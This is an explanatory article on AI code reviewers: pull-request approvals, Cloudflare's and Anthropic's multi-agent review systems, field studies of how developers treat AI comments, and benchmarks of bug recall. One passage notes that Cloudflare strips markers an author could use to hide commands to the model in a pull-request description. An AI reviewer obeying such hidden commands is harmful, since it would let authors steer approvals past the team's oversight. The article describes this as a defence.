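# AI-Generated Code Review Comments and Machine-Written Approvals

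## Code review, review comments and approvals

In code review, software developers read each other's changes to a program before the changes are merged into the team's shared code. A reviewer writes comments on a change and then records a verdict. For most of the practice's history, people did both, but AI reviewers, which are systems built on language models, can now do part of the work. They write comments, and in 2026 some companies began to let them give verdicts too. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot, the company's AI assistant, can submit an approval that counts toward a change's acceptance if an administrator has turned the option on.

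### One small change, from submission to merge

Suppose an online shop offers free delivery on orders above 50 euros, and its owner wants to include orders of exactly 50. A developer changes "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" in the line that compares the order total with 50, and adds a six-line test for an order of exactly 50. She works on a branch, a parallel version of the code that leaves the shared version unchanged. Then she opens a pull request, a proposal to merge her change into the shared code.

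On GitHub, a widely used site for hosting code, the pull request gets its own page with a description, a discussion and the diff, which shows the lines that the change removes and adds. GitHub's *Pull requests* describes the diff as the view that reviewers use to understand a change. Here the diff consists of one altered line and the new test, which a reviewer can read in a minute. But if the shop's invoicing code has its own copy of the 50-euro rule, the diff doesn't show it.

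Automated checks usually start when the pull request opens. Continuous integration (CI) builds the program with the change in it and runs the tests. The shop's tests all pass, but this shows only that the program does what those tests check, and none of them compares the delivery price on the website with the one on the invoice.

Next a colleague reads the diff. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists three decisions he can submit. "Comment" leaves feedback without a verdict, "Approve" signals that the change is ready to merge, and "Request changes" marks feedback that the author should address before merging. He asks the author to replace the bare number 50 with a named constant. She pushes a new version, and he approves it.

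Whether an approval has any force depends on branch protection, a set of rules that administrators attach to an important branch. These rules can require a certain number of approvals from people with write access, an approval from the designated owner of the affected code, passing CI checks, or an answer to every comment. GitHub's *About protected branches* says that GitHub records the state of the diff at the moment of approval. If the diff changes afterwards, an optional setting dismisses the approval as stale. If a team leaves this setting off and has no other rule about late changes, a developer can get an approval and then add code that nobody has read. By default, even strict rules do not bind administrators or anyone else with permission to bypass them.

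The shop requires one approval and passing checks. It has both, and the developer merges.

### What review is for, and what it finds

Bacchelli and Bird observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and classified hundreds of review comments by hand. Finding defects was the main motive for review, but the reviews were less about defects than people expected. They also spread knowledge and made teams more aware of what their members were doing. In the shop, the colleague now knows where the delivery rule is and could fix it if the developer were away. He has also put his name to the change, so two people can answer for it.

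*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces the pull request to a much heavier procedure, the formal inspections that Fagan introduced in 1976. A trained moderator led a small group with assigned roles through an overview, preparation, an inspection meeting, rework and a follow-up. Fagan reported that inspections could find up to 80% of errors before testing. Votta later found that inspectors caught most defects while preparing alone, so the meeting added little, and Johnson and Tjahjono found no significant difference in detection between inspections with and without a meeting. Open-source projects such as the Linux kernel, whose contributors lived too far apart to meet, reviewed changes by email. Web tools followed, and the pull request became the familiar form of review after GitHub launched in 2008.

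Fagan's procedure required someone to verify the rework against a checklist before anything could pass. Pull requests lost that requirement, so a reviewer can approve one with a click, and the record looks the same whether they read the code for an hour or ten seconds.

The lighter form still seems to keep defects out. *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*, a survey by Yang, Gao and colleagues of 327 studies published between 2013 and 2025, reports that unreviewed commits (saved sets of changes) are twice as likely to introduce defects as reviewed ones. *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two* (Bavota and Russo, 2015) cites research on review coverage, the proportion of changes reviewed, in which components with high coverage tended to need fewer fixes after release. Work on four large open-source projects has also linked reviewer involvement to code quality. However, these are correlations from project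 histories, and nobody randomly assigned which changes were reviewed. A team that skips review because it is in a hurry may also write more bugs because of the hurry, which could explain part of the twofold difference.

The most careful count of what reviewers find is from 2009. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius studied nine reviews at a company that makes engineering design software and 23 reviews by university students, with 388 and 371 defects respectively. Mäntylä sat in on the company's sessions and recorded them because the company kept no detailed records. They sorted the findings into functional defects, which may make the system fail when it runs, and evolvability defects, which make code harder to understand or modify, more error-prone, or less compliant with standards. About 75% were evolvability defects. Excluding false positives,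 which were findings that turned out not to be defects, the share was 77% at the company and 85% among the students.

Two features of the study's design push the 75% up. The programmers had already tested their code, which removed the easiest functional defects before review. A defect was also anything the review team agreed was a deviation from quality, a broad definition that lets in many small complaints about names and comments. On the other hand, when the researchers could not tell which kind a defect was, they called it functional, which pushes the 75% down. Sorting the defects took judgment, but the second researcher classified 95 of them independently and agreed with the first on 82%.

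The findings that make up the 75% are still useful, because tests cannot detect code that works but is hard to change, and such code costs money later. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment by Bandi and colleagues with two systems that did the same thing, one of them badly structured. Adding a feature to the badly structured one took 28% longer, and fixing errors took 36% longer. But the 75% figure does show that human review is less effective at catching bugs than people commonly assume, and they tend to judge AI reviewers against that assumption. Human reviewers also raise false alarms. In 130 inspection sessions that Siy and Votta had studied earlier, 22% of the findings were false positives and only 18% were functional defects.

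### How an AI reviewer works

Programs commented on code long before language models did. Kamalı and colleagues recount that Google connected FindBugs to its review process, and that developers resolved over 1,000 of the issues it flagged. FindBugs is a static analyser, a tool that looks for known error patterns without running the program. Google's Tricorder and Facebook's Infer later put static analysis results directly into the review page. These tools could point to a possible crash but could not propose a simpler design. Researchers then tried to use past reviews to produce comments. Yang and colleagues distinguish retrieval-based methods, which look up comments from historical data, from generation-based methods, which train a model to write a new comment for the change at hand. Later generation-based methods used large language models, which could also explore the rest of the code.

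*Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes in unusual detail the system used at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare's engineers first tried several existing AI review tools, which worked fairly well but were not flexible enough for a company of its size. They then asked a language model to find bugs in a diff, and it returned a flood of vague suggestions, nonexistent syntax errors, and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it. The current system splits the work among several agents, which are language models that can act on their own, such as by opening files and searching the code.

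The system first removes files that nobody needs to review, such as automatically generated lists of software versions, and writes the remaining diff to disk file by file. It then collects the pull request description, earlier comments, its own previous findings and any instructions the team has left for AI tools. It also removes markers that an author could use to hide commands to the model in the description.

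The size of the change determines how many agents run. A change of up to ten lines in at most twenty files counts as trivial and gets one general reviewer plus a coordinator. A change of up to a hundred lines gets a slightly larger group. Anything bigger gets the full set, as does any change to a file whose path suggests security. The shop's eight-line change would count as trivial. Size is easy to measure and often a good proxy for risk, but changing a single character in a pricing rule can do more harm than adding a hundred lines of help text.

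In a full review, up to seven specialist agents work at the same time, proposing findings on security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, compliance with Cloudflare's engineering standards, and whether the instructions for AI tools are up to date. Each agent reads the parts of the diff that concern it and can open other source files. Much of the skill in instructing them is specifying what to leave out. The security agent, for instance, is told to ignore theoretical risks that need unlikely preconditions. Each finding is rated critical if it will cause an outage or an attacker could exploit it, warning if it is a measurable regression or a concrete risk, and suggestion if it is an improvement worth considering.

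The coordinator, which runs on a more capable model than the specialists, collects their findings and removes duplicates. It also drops nitpicks, speculation, apparent false positives and findings that contradict the project's conventions. Cloudflare adds that the coordinator reads the source code when it is unsure about a finding. A finding that is wrong but convincing may therefore never be checked. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for a commercial product with the same general design, describes verification as a regular step. Agents propose candidate findings, and the system tests them against the code's actual behaviour, then removes duplicates and ranks the rest by severity.

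**Posting the result.** Here the two systems part ways. Anthropic's posts its findings as comments on the relevant lines, and the findings neither approve nor block. The accompanying check always ends as "neutral", which GitHub's branch protection accepts as a pass, so a team that wants serious findings to stop a merge has to build that rule itself. Cloudflare's system posts one structured comment and then turns whatever the coordinator has kept into a verdict. (Cloudflare hosts its code on GitLab, where a pull request goes by the name of merge request.)

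| What the coordinator has kept | Verdict | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only trivial suggestions | Approved | The system approves |
| Only suggestions, or some warnings without risk to production | Approved with comments | The system approves |
| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Minor issues | The system withdraws any earlier approval of its own |
| Any critical finding, or a risk to production | Significant concerns | The system blocks the merge |

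Cloudflare states that the rubric leans toward approval. An otherwise clean change with a single warning can still be "approved with comments", even though Cloudflare defines a warning as a measurable regression or a concrete risk. A human reviewer can also overrule the system by writing "break glass", which makes it approve the change regardless of what the agents found, so that a team can ship an urgent fix. When a developer answers a finding with "won't fix" or "acknowledged", the next review treats that finding as resolved even though the code hasn't changed.

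Each of Cloudflare's engineering standards consists of SHOULD and MUST statements, according to Reimann's *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*. A newly approved standard produces only advice. Once the company promotes it to "enforced", violating a MUST leads the review system to withhold approval or, in severe cases, to block the merge. Reimann counts close to 230,000 violations in 2026, of which almost 16,000, about 7%, led to a withheld approval.

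Cloudflare reports that between March 10 and April 9, 2026, its system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 pull requests, with a median time of 3 minutes and 39 seconds and an average cost of $1.19. (Anthropic gives an average of 20 minutes and $15–25 for its product.) Cloudflare's system produced 159,103 findings, or 1.2 per review. In the breakdown by specialist, 55% of the findings are suggestions, 40% warnings and 5% critical. Cloudflare writes in its post that the security agent has the highest proportion of critical findings, at 4%, but the figures in the same breakdown work out to nearly 9% for the code quality agent.

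Cloudflare's post claims "impressive accuracy" for the system's findings but gives no figure for it, nor any count of approved changes that later caused trouble. Cloudflare emphasizes that people wrote "break glass" to override the system on only 288 pull requests, 0.6% of the total. This is decent evidence that the system seldom blocks people badly enough to make them override it. It is of little use for judging approvals, since people have no need to override the system when it approves their change. Cloudflare does not regard the system as a replacement for human review. The agents struggle with the reasons behind a design, with bugs that depend on exact timing, and with effects across systems. They can flag a change to an interface but cannot verify that every program that uses it has changed too.

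### What a comment asserts and what an approval asserts

That last limit is the shop's problem. Suppose an AI reviewer finds the second copy of the rule and writes that the invoicing code still charges for delivery on orders of exactly 50 euros. The comment claims a specific error in a specific place, so the developer can open the file and check. If the comment is mistaken, she has lost a few minutes, but the other comments on the page are still as useful as they were.

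An approval is a claim that nothing important is wrong, either in the change itself or in its effects on code outside the diff. A developer who receives one can confirm it only by doing the review again; otherwise she has to take it on trust. A single overlooked defect makes the claim false, and no one may notice until weeks after the merge, when a customer complains about an invoice.

When Anthropic's product finds nothing, it reports that it detected no issues, which is true even if the search was shallow. An approval is a judgment about the code itself, and where branch protection requires one, it is also a permission. GitHub separates assessment from permission in Copilot. If Copilot assesses a change as ready, that doesn't count toward merging unless Copilot also submits a formal approval.

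Cloudflare's rubric bases approval on the findings that remain after the coordinator filters out doubtful ones. Dropping a false finding spares the developer a false alarm, but dropping a true one removes an obstacle to approving faulty code. A stricter filter can therefore make the comments more reliable and the approvals less reliable. In the extreme case, a reviewer that reported only the most obvious bugs and approved everything else would write no false comments but would approve code with less obvious bugs.

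## When an AI review comment is correct and when it is useful

A comment like the one about the shop's invoicing code can be correct but useless to the developer, and she can also act on a comment that is wrong. We therefore need separate names for four properties. A comment is valid if its claim about the code is true, important if ignoring it would have consequences that matter to someone, actionable if the developer can tell from it what to change, and accepted if she acts on it or agrees with it.

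The validity of a review comment depends only on the code, while its importance also depends on what the code is for. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), which describes the AI reviewer that OpenAI built for itself and its customers, notes that a correct comment about a typo in someone's personal research notebook may not be worth making. Whether a comment is accepted depends on the person receiving it, who may be in a hurry or may know something the reviewer doesn't.

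### Where the four properties come apart

A developer can have good reasons to reject a valid comment. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer with more than 200,000 installations on GitHub. CodeRabbit correctly commented that a new function did not handle errors from the server it called. The developer replied that no error handling was intended "during this prototype phase".

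Other true comments repeat what developers already know, or concern something they aren't working on. CodeRabbit flagged a package that kept an outdated library in one team's software, and the developer replied that a ticket for this already existed. It also flagged styling code in another team's pull request, which only reorganised one component, and the developer called the point out of scope. Lin and colleagues count both comments as invalid, although both claims may well have been true. An out-of-scope comment can still be valuable. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) presents as a success the company's reviewer finding an old bug in TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, next to the code that a pull request changed. The bug silently wiped a cache of encryption keys at every sync.

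A comment can also be valid and important but too vague to act on. If the AI reviewer had written only that delivery rules should be consistent across the shop's systems, the developer would have agreed and changed nothing.

A developer may accept a false comment, so counting acceptances can overstate how many comments were correct or useful. Suppose the AI reviewer claims that the order total can be missing when a customer pays by voucher, and suggests a two-line check to prevent a crash. An earlier step always fills in the total, but proving this would mean reading three other files, so the developer applies the suggestion. The comment is counted as accepted, although the program works as before and the next reader has two unnecessary lines to understand.

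### What developers do with AI comments

*Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice* (Olewicki, Da Silva et al., 2024) reports the trial that most clearly separated correctness from usefulness, though its model, GPT-4o, is now several generations old. In the trial, 59 reviewers at the browser maker Mozilla and the games company Ubisoft used a tool called RevMate. It showed its comments to the reviewer before the developer who wrote the change saw them, and the reviewer could post a comment or ignore it and pick a reason. Over 587 reviews, the reviewers accepted 8.1% of the comments at Mozilla and 7.2% at Ubisoft.

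Mozilla reviewers marked only a third of RevMate's comments as incorrect. They dismissed slightly more than a third as trivial, and found another 15% useful as tips but did not post them. RevMate's acceptance rate would therefore have been a poor measure of its accuracy. At Ubisoft, reviewers marked 15% of the comments as incorrect, but they also opened a third of the comments without giving a verdict.

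Developers still reject many comments from newer tools, and error is again only one of the reasons. Lin and colleagues collected 332,693 comments that CodeRabbit made on specific lines of code in 239 open-source repositories from September 2023 to September 2025, and kept the 31,073 that had received a reply. They sorted 297 by hand and had GPT-5.1 label the rest, after checking that its labels agreed substantially with their own. Developers accepted 36.4% of these comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%. The accepted share grew by about half a percentage point a month, so the average understates the acceptance rate at the end of the period.

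In 43.3% of the rejections, the developer said the problem did not exist. In another 42.0%, the developer had knowingly chosen an imperfect solution or preferred a different style, and in the remaining 14.7% the comment was redundant or out of scope. False positives therefore make up about 24% of all CodeRabbit comments with a reply, well below the 56.3% that were rejected. But this figure relies on the developers' word, because GPT-5.1 assigned a reason for each rejection from the comment and the reply, without the code. The labelling instructions also counted a reply as a rejection unless the developer agreed, planned to act or tagged a colleague, even if the reply only asked the tool a question.

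CodeRabbit's mistakes were often basic. In 43.4% of its false positives it had misunderstood the code under review, and in 43.0% how the wider system was meant to work. Only 10.3% occurred because it couldn't see code in other files. CodeRabbit also focuses on harder problems than human reviewers do. About 76% of its comments concerned functionality rather than maintainability, roughly the reverse of the split Mäntylä and Lassenius found in human reviews. Developers rejected 35.1% of its functional comments as invalid, compared with 25.1% of its maintainability comments.

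Most comments get no reply, so reply counts leave them out. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) includes them by using GitHub's record of which comment threads people marked as resolved. It covers 54,713 comments in 341 popular Python repositories. People had resolved 72.9% of the threads started by Copilot, 67.2% of those started by the AI coding tool Cursor, and 54.8% of those started by OpenAI's Codex.

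These rates look far better than CodeRabbit's, but a developer can mark a thread as resolved without changing any code. Developers also leave some threads unresolved after accepting the comment. The researchers read 470 unresolved threads in which the developer who opened the pull request had replied, and in 114 of them the developer had accepted the comment. In 112 the existing code was a deliberate choice, and in 67 the developer said the AI reviewer was wrong.

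These rates are also a poor basis for ranking the three tools. About 88% of the resolved comments from Codex and Cursor were about functional defects, while Copilot's were spread across documentation, design and bugs. Developers generally acted more readily on comments about maintainability than on comments about function, so a tool can have a higher rate because more of its comments are about maintainability.

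A stricter test is whether the code changed as the comment suggested. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) studied four AI tools that run on GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automated jobs. For each comment, they used language models, tested against 150 hand-labelled comments, to compare the file under review with the version the team finally merged. Later changes addressed between 0.9% and 19.2% of the AI comments, depending on the tool, compared with 60% of comments by people in the same repositories.

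The two tools that commented on specific lines did better than the two that commented on whole files. Vague comments were part of the problem, since about 40% of the comments from the most popular tool contained no specific suggestion. Sun and colleagues call such comments "invalid", meaning not specific and actionable, so a false comment with a precise instruction would count as valid.

Companies that have measured changes to their own code report higher rates for their tools. Atlassian, which makes the AI reviewer Rovo Dev, says that developers on its internal projects resolved 36% to 43% of the tool's comments on readability, bugs and maintainability. They resolved fewer of its comments on design, which often call for more work than fits in the current pull request. Trębacz and colleagues report that developers at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of the comments from the company's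 AI reviewer.

### Why the figures are so far apart

Anthropic's figures for its own reviewer, Code Review, look better than any of these. According to the company's March 2026 announcement, 16% of its pull requests used to get substantive review comments, and now 54% do. The reviewer finds issues in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of those with under 50, with an average of 0.5. Anthropic's engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

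The 54% is the share of pull requests that get comments, and it would have risen even if the additional comments had been wrong. The "less than 1%" is closer to a measure of validity, but how close depends on how the engineers mark findings, which the announcement doesn't explain. According to the product's documentation, each comment has a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button, and the thumbs-down is for findings that are "wrong or noisy". If the engineers use the same buttons, the figure combines false comments with true ones that nobody wanted.

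People also rarely press feedback buttons. Google's AutoCommenter checks code against the company's recommended practices. According to *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024), only about 10% of its review comments received explicit feedback, although developers resolved about 40% by changing the code. If Anthropic's engineers also rate only 10% of findings, then the 1% of all findings they mark as incorrect would be 10% of those they rate, and 90% of all findings would have no rating. They may rate many more, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the share. OpenAI's claim that over 80% of reactions to its comments are positive also leaves out every comment that got no reaction.

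Such counts can differ widely for a single tool. In an invented example, an AI reviewer posts 100 comments, 70 of them valid. Developers change the code in response to 45 comments and mark 75 threads as resolved. They reply to 10 comments, agree with 4 of those, and mark one comment as incorrect.

| What the team counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Comments that are true when someone checks them against the code | 70% |
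| Comments that led to a code change | 45% |
| Threads that developers marked as resolved | 75% |
| Comments that developers agreed with, among those with a reply | 40% |
| Comments that developers marked as incorrect | 1% |

All the percentages are accurate, but only the top row measures validity. The other rows could have been the same even if only 50 of the comments had been valid.

The word "precision" can mislead. *The Verification Stack* (2026), OpenHands' account of its own review bot, defines it as the share of the bot's suggestions that developers incorporate, and counts a pull request without suggestions as 100%. If a bot makes no suggestions on half of the pull requests, and developers incorporate 40% of its suggestions on each of the others, its average precision per pull request is 70%.

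Habits also differ between teams. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), developers labelled 55% of one bot's comments as "Resolved" in one project and 90% in another. RevMate's acceptance rates were low partly because a reviewer at Ubisoft who accepted a comment had to send it to a colleague under their own name, which takes more conviction than closing a thread.

But some of the gap between the tools is probably real. The tools Sun and colleagues studied used older models, and the most popular one sent the model only the diff. Trębacz and colleagues tested AI comments directly by having people judge them on recent changes to well-known open-source projects. GPT-5 found many serious problems when it saw only the diff, but it also raised a lot of false alarms. It caught more critical issues with fewer false alarms when it could access the whole repository and run code.

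### Is an accepted comment a correct one?

Treating a developer's acceptance of a comment as evidence that the comment was correct assumes that the record shows what she really did, that she checked the claim before acting, and that her check gave the right answer. The argument for relying on acceptance is that few people check comments independently, and developers know their own code, so a comment they act on was probably right.

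Review records are often a poor guide to whether developers acted on a comment. Where branch protection requires every comment thread to be resolved, developers have a reason to close threads they disagree with. Checking for later changes in the code is better, but code under review changes for many reasons. In the data of Sun and colleagues, the file changed after 92% of the human comments, but the changes addressed only 60% of the comments. Counting every later change as a success would have overstated the success rate by about half.

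Whether developers check a comment before acting on it is harder to establish, because acting can be less work than checking. Cynthia and colleagues found that developers acted on 75.5% of the comments that came with a ready-made code change and 64.6% of the others. A ready-made change does not make a comment any more accurate, although AI reviewers may offer one mainly when the problem is clear, which would explain part of the difference. In the RevMate trial, Ubisoft's reviewers spent a median of 27.6 seconds on a comment they accepted, which is plenty of time to check a remark about a name but very little to check a claim about how two parts of a program interact, even with the code already open.

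Developers who check a comment can still misjudge it. In the CodeRabbit data, 7.3% of comments led to a discussion, and in some of these the developer was unsure and wanted to ask others, such as the team responsible for the server. Other developers presumably decided alone and were wrong, either accepting false comments or rejecting correct ones. The field studies sort comments by how developers reacted, so they cannot show how many of the accepted comments were false.

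I would still count acceptance as evidence that a comment was correct, but it's weak evidence, and weaker still when accepting takes one click. It becomes much stronger if the developer adds a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. Rejection is even weaker evidence that a comment was wrong, since fewer than half of the rejected comments in the CodeRabbit data were false positives. We can infer almost nothing when a comment gets no response, which was the case for about 91% of CodeRabbit's comments.

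### When a doubtful comment is worth posting

An AI reviewer has to decide what to post before anyone has reacted. Suppose a finding is valid with probability p, a valid comment saves the team B minutes, and a false one costs C minutes. Posting pays on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C).

If catching a bug in review saves an hour and a false alarm wastes five minutes, a comment is worth posting when its chance of being correct is above 5/65, or about 8%. Under these assumptions, a tool should post its doubtful findings even if eleven out of twelve are false.

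Trębacz and colleagues give a similar formula for OpenAI's reviewer, with one more term. Someone has to verify a comment whether it is right or wrong, so they always subtract the effort of verification, and subtract the damage from a false alarm separately. If verification takes three minutes and the other figures stay the same, the threshold rises to 8/65, or about 12%.

The more important a comment is, the larger B is. A remark about a confusing name might save two minutes. With C still at five minutes, the formula gives a threshold of 5/7, so the remark is worth posting only if it has at least a 71% chance of being correct. Anthropic describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken authentication for a production service. If a warning would prevent ten hours of lost work, the threshold falls below 1%. It therefore makes little sense to hold all comments to the same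 standard of certainty. Anthropic's documentation shows how a team can set different standards, for example by instructing the reviewer to post at most five minor remarks per review or to cite a line of source code for any claim about the program's behaviour.

The harm from a false alarm is harder to estimate. At Ubisoft, reviewers spent a median of 16 seconds on a comment they did not accept. With C at 16 seconds and B at an hour, the threshold falls to about 0.4%, which would justify posting almost any comment. Few developers would put up with such a tool for long, so false alarms must do harm beyond the seconds spent dismissing them.

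This calculation omits the effect on later comments. A developer who has chased several false alarms reads the next comment less carefully or skips it, and that comment may be valid. If half of all false alarms make someone skip a valid comment that would have saved an hour, each false alarm loses an average of 30 minutes on top of the original five. C is then 35 and the threshold is 35/95, or 37%. If every false alarm does so, C is 65 and the threshold is 52%.

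This can make a tool that finds more bugs less useful to the team. For example, a selective tool might post 20 comments in a month, 14 of them valid, while a noisier one posts the same 20 plus another 80, of which 16 are valid. Of the additional comments, 20% are valid, well above the original threshold of 8%. If developers read everything, the selective tool saves 14 × 60 − 6 × 5 = 810 minutes and the noisier one saves 30 × 60 − 70 × 5 = 1,450. But if the noise leads them to read only 40% of the noisier tool's comments, chosen at random, the saving drops to 580 minutes, and they catch on average 12 of the 30 bugs it pointed out.

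Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI write that people bypass a noisy system, so they accepted "modestly reduced recall" in return for comments developers would trust. Customers can adjust this tradeoff with written instructions, from reporting only problems that are certain and critical to reporting as much as possible. The argument is plausible, but the post contains no measurement of how quickly false alarms wear down developers' attention, and the right threshold for reporting a problem depends heavily on that. If developers are more patient than OpenAI assumes, its reviewer is withholding findings they would want to see.

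Another way to cut noise is to hide the comments that developers will probably reject. Lin and colleagues trained small language models to predict these rejections for CodeRabbit's comments. The best model caught 87% of the rejections in their test set, but only 68% of the comments it flagged had been rejected. Developers had accepted or discussed the rest, so a team that used the model as a filter would lose some valuable comments. The model also learns from developers' past rejections, which include plenty of true comments. If the shop's developers have usually dismissed comments about files outside their own change, such a filter could learn to hide the warning about the invoicing code.

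## How many defects AI reviewers find and miss

If an AI reviewer misses the bug in the shop's invoicing code, developers have no comment to accept, reject or resolve, so the miss doesn't appear in any of the counts above. Misses do lower recall, which is the share of the defects present that a reviewer finds. A reviewer that finds two of three defects has a recall of 67%, but calculating this requires knowing about the third defect. In everyday work, teams don't have a complete list of the defects in a change, because they review the change to find them.

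Researchers test AI reviewers on old pull requests in which at least some of the defects are now known. A set of these test cases, together with a scoring method, is called a benchmark, and the list of defects it treats as the right answers is its ground truth. Some benchmarks take their ground truth from what human reviewers wrote at the time, and others from bugs that developers later fixed. Results differ a great deal between the two kinds.

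### Human comments as the answer key

CodeReviewer, a dataset and model that Li, Lu and colleagues published in 2022, paired diff fragments with the comments people wrote on them. The researchers scored a machine's comment by how closely its wording matched the human one. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) show how this can fail in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*. In a library for writing Telegram bots, a human reviewer noticed that new code read the contents of rows in a keyboard layout before checking that they were rows, so malformed input would crash it. OpenAI's Codex made the same point in different words, and its comment scored 0 out of 100 on BLEU-4, a common measure based on shared sequences of up to four words.

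*SWR-Bench* (2025) gives the AI reviewer the full pull request and has a language model judge whether its comments match the problems that people identified. When a pull request contained more problems, AI reviewers found a much smaller share of them (recall), but about the same share of their comments were correct (precision).

When human comments are the ground truth, an AI reviewer gets full credit for repeating a human reviewer's nitpick, but a real bug that the human reviewers overlooked counts as a false positive and lowers the AI reviewer's precision.

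Zhang and colleagues also used human comments for their benchmark, c-CRAB, but scored AI reviewers with tests instead of comparing texts. They started with 1,313 comments on 671 pull requests and discarded those that no test could verify. GPT-5.2 then wrote tests that fail on the code under review and pass on the version that fixes the problem. The researchers also dropped every comment that a coding agent could not turn into a passing revision, which left 234 comments on 184 pull requests. To score an AI reviewer, they give its comments to the same coding agent, let it revise the code, and run the tests.

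Because of that last step, the human reviewers score 100% by construction, even if they overlooked most of the bugs in these pull requests. The four AI tools scored between 20.1% (Codex) and 32.1% (Anthropic's Claude Code), and together they passed 41.5% of the tests. These scores don't show that people find three to five times as many problems as AI tools.

An AI reviewer can also find the right problem and still fail the test. About 82% of the tests inspect the text of the code without running it. In one case, a human reviewer asked to remove a text field's 200-character limit. Claude Code objected to the same limit but suggested raising it, and the test passed only if the field had no limit. On the 42 tests that run the code, Claude Code and Codex both scored 38.1%, although Claude Code wrote four times as many comments. Zhang and colleagues also read 92 AI comments on six of the pull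 requests and judged 84% of them useful, so many comments that earned no credit were probably worth reading.

### Bugs that someone later fixed

A bug fix is better evidence of a defect than a comment, because someone bothered to repair the defect. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) starts from SWE-Bench, a collection of real bug reports and fixes from open-source Python projects. It traces the lines changed by each fix back to the pull request that presumably introduced the bug, using "git blame", a command that shows which commit last touched a line. AI reviewers then review that pull request as if it were new.

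On the 174 most carefully vetted cases, the best systems found about a third of the known bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist, the only commercial product tested, found 8.1%, but 78.0% of its comments counted as useful, so a team that looked only at the comments would have thought well of it. The standard for usefulness was also lenient, because the language models judging the comments were told to call one noise only if it was really annoying or unhelpful. These judges agreed on which systems were better but gave them different scores, and three developers who labelled 60 of the comments often disagreed.

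The shop's bug shows a weakness of tracing bugs with git blame. The developer caused it by changing the rule on the website, but the fix will change a line in the invoicing code. Git blame will then point to whoever wrote that line, perhaps years earlier, when it was correct. A benchmark built this way would either test AI reviewers on a pull request that didn't cause the bug or, if someone checked the case, leave the case out. Bugs that a change causes in code it doesn't touch are therefore probably rarer in such benchmarks than in real projects.

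### How CRBugBench works

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses both sources of evidence. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, wanted to know whether AI reviewers are good enough for a "lights-off" factory, where AI writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 tasks from 98 popular open-source repositories in five programming languages, and 800 from two large private repositories at one company.

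Half of the open-source tasks contain a bug that a human reviewer caught before the merge. To find these bugs, the researchers collected review threads from merged pull requests and removed comments that were written by bots, very short, or rejected by the developer. They sampled 8,639 of the remaining threads and used a language model to discard any that weren't about a bug, such as remarks on style or naming, leaving 865 bugs.

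The other half contain a bug that escaped review and was reported and fixed after the merge. The researchers found these by tracing fixes back with git blame. They kept the 1,168 cases with the clearest trace, at most 12 per repository, and had Claude Opus 4.8 check whether the blamed lines had introduced the bug. It rejected 37% of them, which shows how unreliable git blame is without a check. Filtering out badly described bugs left 689 cases. The researchers then cut both groups to 500.

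To check the result, they drew 40 bugs at random and judged whether each was a concrete defect that a reviewer could have detected with the context available. They found that 37 of them, or 92.5%, met both criteria. With a sample this small, the true share could be from about 80% to 97%. If it is 92.5%, some of the remaining tasks have no right answer, and even a perfect reviewer would score below 100%.

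In each task, an agent gets a copy of the repository from before the change, with all later history deleted, plus the change itself and its title and description. Nobody tells the agent that there is a bug. It lists its findings, ranked by severity. Three language models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Flash) then vote on whether each finding matches the known bug. The researchers labelled 40 samples themselves, and their labels agreed with the majority vote with a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

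The main measure is recall in the top five, the share of tasks in which one of the agent's five highest-ranked findings matches the known bug. The limit reflects that developers will read only so many findings. Without it, an agent could raise its score by listing every conceivable problem.

### What the best agents find

The best agent, Claude Opus 5, listed 71.9% of the open-source bugs among its top five findings, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, which is five months older. A review by Opus 5 cost $2.97 on average and took just under ten minutes. All the models in this comparison ran in the command-line tool for GitHub Copilot. Microsoft owns GitHub.

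The 71.9% is an average of two results. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The first group is easier by design, since at least one person had already spotted each bug by reading the change. The second result matters more to a team that already reviews its code, because its reviewers would have let these bugs through.

The table averages the two groups, and it shows that the progress depends on how much of a review a developer reads.

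| Model | Recall, first finding only | Recall, top three | Recall, top five | Findings per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42% | 63% | 72% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 55% | 58% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 54% | 57% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36% | 47% | 48% | 2.3 |

Opus 5 is 6 percentage points better than Opus 4.6 for a developer who reads only the first finding, and 24 points better for one who reads five. Opus 4.6 averaged 2.3 findings per review, so there was often no fourth or fifth finding to read. Much of the gain in five months therefore came from longer lists, which contain more real bugs but also take longer to read.

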